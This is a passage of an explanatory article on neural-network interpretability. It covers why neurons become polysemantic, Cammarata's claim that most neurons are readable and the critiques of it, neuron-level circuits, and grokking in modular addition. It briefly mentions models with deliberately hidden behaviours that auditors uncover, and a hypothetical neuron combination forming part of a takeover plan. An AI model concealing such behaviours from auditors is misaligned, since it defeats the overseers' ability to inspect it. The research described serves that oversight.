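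A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. If both neurons in the example had a bias of 1, the second feature would produce 0.29 and 1.71. The ReLU would leave both numbers unchanged because they are positive, and the next layer could subtract the bias. So rotation may explain some polysemantic neurons even in layers with a ReLU.

### Accidents at the start of training

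Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even when there are plenty of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network much like the toy models of superposition, with two important differences. The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are features, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations. Each training example has exactly one feature on, at strength 1. The loss for feature i is then

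(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + the sum of ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all other features j + λ × the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of wᵢ

where wᵢ lists the weights between feature i and each neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes the length of wᵢ towards 1, the second penalises false signals, and the third pushes every weight towards zero.

At the start, a feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Leaving out constant factors, the first term makes a weight of size w grow at the rate (1 − |wᵢ|²) × w, while the penalty shrinks it at the constant rate λ. If λ is 0.01 and |wᵢ|² has reached 0.9, a weight of 0.3 grows at 0.03 and shrinks at 0.01, so it gets larger. A weight of 0.05 grows at 0.005 and shrinks at 0.01, so it disappears. The two rates are equal for a weight of 0.1. This threshold rises as the length of wᵢ approaches 1, eliminating more and more weights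 until only one is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

Two features can therefore end up on the same neuron if both happen to have their largest starting weight there. The probability of such collisions can be calculated in the same way as that of shared birthdays. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding, so we expect about five colliding pairs. The chance of no collisions is only about 0.6%, even though there are ten neurons for every feature.

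If the two weights in a collision have the same sign, each feature produces a false signal in the readout of the other, and training drives one or both of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false signal is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so the collision does not increase the loss and training leaves it in place. Since half of all collisions have opposite signs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about 2.5, or in general about n²/4m for n features and m neurons. The researchers tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and found the constant of 1/4 to be fairly accurate. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the low end of that range and about 4 at the high end.

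Features that share a neuron in this way point in opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy models, but here the layer has enough neurons to represent them separately. Adding neurons is also an inefficient way to prevent this sharing. To bring the expected number of shared neurons below one, a layer needs about 2,500 neurons for 100 features and about 250,000 for 1,000 features.

It is unclear how far this applies to real networks. One reader of the preliminary report objected that the training data never had two features on together. When two features that share a neuron are on together, the network misses both, so the reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if this happened often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features do rarely appear together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. They also acknowledge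 that this penalty on activations is uncommon in practice. The 2024 paper partly addresses this second concern by identifying random noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found shared neurons in a network trained without such a penalty, on inputs with two to six variables on at once. The network had 16 hidden neurons and learned to detect whether both variables were on in at least one of eight pairs. It could have used one neuron for each pair and left the other eight unused, but it spread each pair over several neurons, and one neuron responded to four different pairs.

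Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training finds overlapping solutions because there are so many more of them. There are about 500 million ways to give each of eight pairs its own neuron out of 16. If each pair uses any five neurons, there are about 10²⁹ ways, although many of these would overlap too much to work. But a count of solutions doesn't show how easily gradient descent reaches each kind. Sharing neurons may also do unusually little harm in their task, since the network never had to output which pair was on. Still, a result from Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gives the hypothesis some support. By steering training towards a different solution, they made toy models less polysemantic without increasing the loss.

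Some evidence suggests that chance is not the only reason features share a neuron. If it were, the same features would rarely share a neuron in two networks with different starting weights. In layers of 1,000 neurons, a given pair would do so in both networks about once in a million cases. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, searched two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, for features that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. They found patterns of interference common to both models, and interventions based on these patterns also worked on models with other architectures and training. Something in the data or the task must produce these patterns, and perhaps the features are related in a way people don't recognise. However, the interventions used only the patterns the two models shared, so we can't infer from their success what fraction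 of all interference is accidental.

### Protection against noise

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. If only one neuron represents a feature and dropout switches each neuron off half of the time, the network loses the feature half of the time. If three neurons each represent the feature, the network loses it only one time in eight.

Giving every feature its own three neurons would triple the width of the layer, but features can share. Take seven neurons and seven features, and let each feature activate three neurons:

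- A: 1, 2, 3
- B: 1, 4, 5
- C: 1, 6, 7
- D: 2, 4, 6
- E: 2, 5, 7
- F: 3, 4, 7
- G: 3, 5, 6

Any two of these features share exactly one neuron. If one neuron fails while a single feature is on, at least two of that feature's neurons remain active. No other feature uses more than one of them, so the next layer can still identify the feature. With one neuron per feature, the same failure could erase the feature. Each neuron in this code responds to three features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

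Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, describe the general trade-off. If dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its original capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep 1 − D. With five layers and D at 20%, the code without redundancy keeps 33%, while the error-correcting code can keep 80%. They trained a network to reconstruct its inputs under dropout and found that information did not decay from layer to layer the way it would without error correction. They also found some redundancy in a separate image network trained without dropout, mainly in the early and late layers, so deliberately added noise is probably not the only cause.

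Redundancy uses up space, so it should leave room for fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder to estimate what share pᵢ of the total activation belongs to each feature, and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

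Four equally active features give F = 4, but if one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. More dropout steadily lowered F, by up to 50%, and narrow networks were the most sensitive.

If dropout also makes neurons more polysemantic, as Marshall and Kirchner argue, polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls, which would be strong evidence that the two are different. But Bereska and colleagues did not count polysemantic neurons in these networks, and they call the analysis exploratory. The networks' accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks had learned less.

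### One word counted as two concepts

Sometimes a neuron looks polysemantic because of how researchers classify the inputs. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" will be active in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. A researcher who sorts inputs by meaning will record two unrelated concepts.

To find out how often this happens, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from a collection of text in which human annotators had marked the meaning of each word. They then compared activations on four kinds of sentence pairs, as in this example:

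| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

In all nine language models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word made activations more similar than a shared meaning did. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations) was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To compare models, this gap was divided by the difference between the highest similarity in the table (top left) and the lowest (bottom right). The result was 0.45 for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's influence weakened with depth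 but remained greater than the meaning's.

The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons is smaller than these figures might suggest. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied a standard score to their data, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word. However, this figure covers only inputs they had chosen because they contained ambiguous words. When they corrected GPT-2's scores for neurons that detect particular words, an average of 10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

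Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on an ambiguous word did not distinguish between its meanings, and using four times as many features made little difference. Such features need not represent the form of a word, although Ait Hou and Hwa interpret them that way. One of their examples was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded alike to both meanings of 232 words, so it can't be a detector for any one of those words.

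Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see a single theme where there is none. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, looked at the inputs that most strongly activated each neuron. They found coherent patterns about as often for random directions in activation space as for neurons.

### How to measure the share of each cause

In a 2024 review that Shi and colleagues discuss, Bereska and Gavves considered rotation, protection against noise and lack of space as competing explanations. They adopted lack of space as a working hypothesis.

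Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Doing so would require a known list of features. Researchers could create one by adding a few hundred invented properties to the training text of small language models, with each property worded in several ways. They could then train many copies with different layer widths, dropout rates and random starting weights, and count how many neurons respond to more than one invented property.

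Each cause should produce different experimental results. Sharing caused by a lack of space should depend on the number of features per neuron and largely disappear once the layers are wide enough for the task. Accidental sharing should fall only in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, and affect different pairs of features when the starting weights change. Sharing that protects against noise should increase with dropout, even in wide layers. If rotation is responsible, a single rotation of the layer should separate all the features. If a neuron responds to two properties only when they share a wording, the sharing is an artefact of how the researchers sorted the inputs.

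Lecomte and colleagues proposed a possible remedy for accidental sharing that can also be used to test individual neurons. A researcher duplicates a neuron that represents two features, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, adds a little noise to their incoming weights, and continues training. If each copy takes over one of the features, the sharing was probably accidental.

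Even if an experiment succeeds, the shares of polysemanticity due to each cause might not add up to 100%, because the causes interact. For example, dropout makes networks spread each feature over more neurons, which leaves less space for other features. Invented properties may also behave differently from the features a model learns from ordinary text.

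## Are single neurons as unreadable as was thought?

These explanations all assume that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, six years after helping to establish it. He argues that most neurons have one main job, and that researchers missed this because they used weak tools on networks with design flaws. His critics think he defines "one job" too broadly.

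### How researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 explainer from Astral Codex Ten, adds cat legs to the list and treats the neuron as evidence for superposition. The 2020 article also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network stored "car" as a combination that later layers could recover. The last layer looked the least readable. Researchers thought that people could understand only about 5% of its neurons, according to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

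Two studies of language models in 2023 were just as discouraging. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used one language model to write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then guess the neuron's activations from the description alone. By the project's most generous measure, this worked for about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%).

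Researchers had two further reasons to study something other than single neurons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from one layer to the next, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Much of the field therefore stopped studying neurons and trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe both reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and then dispute them.

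### A second look at the cats and cars

Early researchers often used feature visualisation to learn what an image neuron detects. A program starts with random pixels and adjusts them in small steps to raise the neuron's activation, much as gradient descent adjusts weights, and a person then interprets the resulting picture. According to 高, the picture can mislead because InceptionV1's training images include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear even if the neuron detects something else. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce. They looked at what suppresses each neuron most as well as what excites it.

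Cammarata had seen the images for neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common. He then saw a V shape almost at once. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables. Round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

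"V shape" describes the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it also covers flames and pool tables, but it may still be incomplete. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature. Researchers could test how much the V explains by showing the network sharp Vs on many other objects, along with cats and cars photographed so that no V is visible. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally sharp V elsewhere, the neuron is responding to more than the V shape.

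Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit with the dog neurons. He thinks these neurons detect a pose, a symmetrical object facing the camera, and that feature visualisation showed dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars. He reports that the team traced the circuit, switched parts of it off, and found that the signal from a car passes through the pose neurons to later circuits, some for cars and some for dogs. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons. If the network had stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, a later part of the network would have to read that combination, and Cammarata says none does. This is better evidence than the V shape because it depends on what the network does with the signal, not only on how a person interprets a set of pictures.

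### InceptionV1 with a better design

Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on the design of the network. He retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the new version, 99–100% were. (高's headline applies the 99% to AI in general, but it comes from the last layer of an image network.)

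This result shows that a shortage of neurons can't have made muddled neurons unavoidable, because a network of the same size, trained on the same images, can do without them. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the new design, because the tools had improved too. 高 reports that even the original network looked much more readable with the new tools.

Cammarata then trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might cover cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for different kinds of car. In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut an early layer, 3b, which signals cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One of them, for curves and loops, replaced ten earlier detectors that had each covered a different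 angle.

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features shared neurons only when the features were rare. Curves appear somewhere in nearly every photograph, so the theory of superposition may predict little sharing in a layer that detects them, even one with so few neurons. A better test would limit the number of neurons in a layer that handles thousands of rare features, such as the names of people and places in a language model.

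### Neurons that branch out

Even in readable networks, some neurons respond to an odd mixture of things. Cammarata attributes most of this to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives an example with images, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Anyone who saw only its responses to rapeseed and broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

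Sometimes an observer can't see what connects the inputs a neuron responds to. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata on a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters. The mixture seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them.

Recursive generalisation and superposition lead to different predictions. In superposition, features share neurons because they rarely occur together. Many groupings would therefore work almost equally well, and a second training run could produce different ones. If neurons branch out, as recursive generalisation proposes, the features they group should be related, similar groupings should appear in separately trained networks, and each branch should appear after the one it grew from. Cammarata retrained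 InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them branch out into neighbouring features during training. The shared patterns of interference that Gong and colleagues found in two language models also fit this account.

The weakness of the idea is its flexibility. A chain with enough links can connect almost any two things, and a researcher who expects a link will probably keep looking until one turns up. To measure how often this happens, researchers could apply the same tools to real neurons and to fake ones, whose "activating inputs" come from several unrelated neurons, and compare how often a connecting theme turns up in each. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw coherent patterns in random directions, which is a good reason to run this control.

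Even a correct history of how a neuron developed removes only part of the opacity. Someone who knew that a neuron first responded to "iy" and then to "diy" could not have predicted that it would add "do it yourself" rather than, say, "home repairs". A description that predicts the neuron's activations still has to list each of the things it responds to.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

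A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is only −0.14, so the activations are about −0.3 and 0.3, and the gate is nearly closed. Because the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, Cammarata counts the two poles separately. If 10% of poles fail his test, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. A neuron that passes at both poles may still serve a different function at each.

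The 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, as thezvi points out, though news reports often set them side by side. Hindustan Times reports a figure that shows more clearly what changed. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

| | About 1.7% (2023) | About 70% (2026) | About 90% (2026) |
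|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What counts as one unit | neuron | neuron | neuron pole |
| Test | a description predicts activations well | one main meaning | one main job |

The first two figures describe the same model, so the model can't explain the difference. Neither can sampling error, which is only about four percentage points each way with 500 neurons. The difference must come from better tools, an easier test or both. Only the smaller increase, from 70% to 90%, could reflect a model with more readable neurons, and part of that increase may come from counting poles.

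The two tests can disagree about the same neuron. Suppose that over 1,000 words a neuron has an activation of 4 on ten words related to the *Titanic*, 1 on 300 other words, and 0 on the rest. Most people would describe it as a *Titanic* neuron. But if the description "*Titanic*" leads a model to guess 1 for those ten words and 0 for all the others, the correlation between guesses and activations is 0.63. The 2023 project scored descriptions by correlation, and its 1.7% counts only neurons that scored above 0.7, so this neuron would have failed. Researchers could separate the effect of better tools from that of an easier test by writing new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons and scoring them the old way.

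The 90% figure is most uncertain for weak activations. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how far down the range of activations one looks. Qwen's *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. If these count as separate jobs, the percentage falls. When Cammarata examined some small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Errors can also make neurons look less interpretable than they are. His tool reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

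Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. Cammarata replies that the exact count matters little, and that the reason several things share a neuron matters more. This reply is reasonable if the question is whether networks pack features together arbitrarily, but the looseness matters a great deal if a person wants to predict what a neuron will do, because a loose description makes those predictions less precise.

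### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Whatever each neuron means, a model whose every prediction depended on all its neurons would be hard to explain. Several studies have therefore measured how many can be switched off. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their influence on the difference between the two scores, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

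faithfulness = (score difference with only the circuit − difference with no neurons) ÷ (difference in the full model − difference with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that all neurons are fixed at their averages. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0 with no neurons, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also tested whether fixing only the circuit's neurons removes the model's preference. They selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so this is fewer than one in 2,000.

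Circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders were no smaller than those built from neurons. Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders. The earlier studies estimated influence with a noisy method, which Arora and colleagues replaced. The earlier studies also used the layer's outputs as the baseline, instead of the neurons' own activations. A layer of Llama has 14,336 neurons, but they all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so each of the layer's 4,096 outputs mixes contributions from every neuron. Using the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

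Superposition would remain even if every neuron were readable. If each of the 14,336 neurons stood for exactly one feature, the vectors they write still could not all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions. By the formula for total overlap given earlier, the typical inner product between two of them would be at least 0.013. This overlap is small, but researchers who study the residual stream would still have to separate overlapping directions.

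Choosing between two verb forms is a very narrow task. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a broader one, predicting text in general. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

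inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the experiment left one subnetwork untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of the neurons in use. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss, which is still a small share.

inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold.

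| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 286,000 neurons here are consistent with the 200 in Llama, because the 200 account for only one preference between two words, while the 286,000 preserve nearly all of the model's information about the next token. The 286,000 is also an upper limit, since this method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, and ranking them by influence might require fewer. Still, a full explanation of one prediction could have a very large number of parts. Reading 286,000 neuron labels at one second each would take more than three days.

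The router may also account for some of the sparsity in a mixture of experts. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, and if those are all alike, the neuron will look selective. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

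### Testing what a neuron does

Tigges and colleagues also tried to replace judgements of meaning with tests. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections, so activations on texts that look different belong to the same mode if the model uses them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

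AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off and its activations were replaced with a model's guesses, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely fitted known examples would probably not have led to stronger ones.

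The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Out of a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out about 50,000. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron. The 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. The descriptions therefore work best for the most influential activations, but leave the weaker ones largely undescribed.

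Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes to the residual stream, whereas descriptions usually cover what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector w, multiplied by its activation, so an activation of 2 adds 2w and one of −3 adds −3w. They interpreted these vectors with a tool they call the J-lens, which appears to be the technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

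One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

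This rate is much lower than studies of inputs would suggest, partly because it measures what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. The John neuron passes Shone and Dunlap's test, although a researcher who sorted its inputs by topic would call it polysemantic. Their result means that a neuron's contribution is usually easy to name, but it doesn't show how many different situations produce that contribution. If the J-lens finds only concepts that the model could put into words, it could also miss contributions for which there is no word.

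Their other experiments address the two remaining objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons without becoming unreadable.

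### What labels leave out

Suppose that every neuron had an accurate label. Nanda's second worry is that this would still not guarantee a complete picture. In the example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The arithmetic of such a combination is simple. Take a neuron in the next layer that computes

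max(0, pointed + socks − 1.5)

If each input is 0 or 1, this neuron's activation is 0.5 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The labels "pointed objects" and "socks" are both correct, but they don't show what the two neurons do together. A label for the third neuron would help here, but in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, the result of each combination is spread over many neurons, so no single label would reveal it. Checking every combination is impractical, since 286,000 active neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

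Cammarata expects the work to become easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. But he accepts that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This is compatible with 90% of neuron poles having a main job, because a list of jobs does not explain how the neurons work together.

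In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons for practical safety work, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers had the advantage of the labels, but the gap would also be expected if models represent harm partly through combinations of neurons.

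## How networks generalise: stored cases, rough rules and unfamiliar algorithms

A network can reach the right answers by following one short rule, adding up many rough rules or storing thousands of cases, and the answers alone often don't show which method it uses. Labelling every neuron would do more to explain a network that followed one short rule than one that had stored thousands of cases. The method matters most when the network generalises, or handles inputs that were not in its training data.

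### Why training favours rules, and which rules

The standard test case is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. On a clock with 113 hours, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A table must list every sum and gives no answer for any it leaves out, whereas a rule for adding takes up the same space however many sums it covers.

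Networks that learn rules often have enough room to store every training case in a table instead. In the best-known experiment on modular addition, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network with roughly 225,000 weights on about 3,800 of the sums, so a table would have fitted easily. The pressure towards a rule came from weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The fraction here was 0.1%, which halves a weight about every 700 steps unless the slope of the loss keeps pushing it back up. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuits matter in this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. It explains the outcome by how efficiently each uses its weights, since a table needs more weight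 for every extra case and a rule does not.

Small weights do not make a rule readable, though, and nothing in the loss measures whether a person could follow it. Suppose the output has to be twice the activation of one neuron, and another neuron happens to have identical activations. Weight decay acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Using one neuron with a weight of 2 gives a penalty of 4, while using both with weights of 1 gives a penalty of 2. The second network has the smaller penalty, but it takes longer to describe because it does the same job in two places.

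### From stored examples to stored features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, watched a network change from storing cases to storing general features. They used the toy reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues but limited the number of training examples. The data had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, so a typical example contained about ten. The hidden layer had only two dimensions, so they could draw everything in it.

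When there were few training examples, the feature directions showed no clear pattern. But when the researchers plotted the hidden activations for each training example, these lay at the corners of a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The network was storing whole examples as if they were features. Examples can overlap in storage without interfering with each other because the network receives only one at a time.

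With many thousands of examples, the examples no longer formed a polygon. Instead, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate amounts of data, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear shape, and adding training data made the network worse on new examples before improving it.

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same sequence, but the pentagon appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. Stronger weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, did not change the point at which the network began to store features, but making the features more common did. In this model, the network began to store features once each had appeared in roughly ten examples.

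Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and that example replaced one of the five features. Text from the web contains many repeated passages, so a language model might store both training examples and general features in the same layer. Henighan and colleagues don't know whether their account applies to real models. If it does, a researcher who searches such a layer only for general features won't be able to make sense of the part that stores training examples.

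### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues' network was a single-layer transformer. It soon gave the right answer to every sum in its training data but did badly on the 70% of sums it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

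To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered its weights. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is w = 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

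cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 10 and 5 these give 0 and 1, which is the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network still has to turn this point into a score for each possible answer c. It does so with a weighted sum that equals

cos(w(a + b − c))

For c = 3, the angle is 30° × (10 + 5 − 3) = 360°. This is a whole turn, so its cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For any wrong answer, a + b − c is not a multiple of 12, so the angle is not a whole number of turns and the score is lower.

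The score for 4 o'clock is 0.87, however, which is uncomfortably close to 1. On a circle with 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Suppose a second circle puts consecutive hours 150° apart instead of 30°. For 10 + 5, some of the scores are:

| Possible answer | Circle with 30° steps | Circle with 150° steps | Total |
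|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
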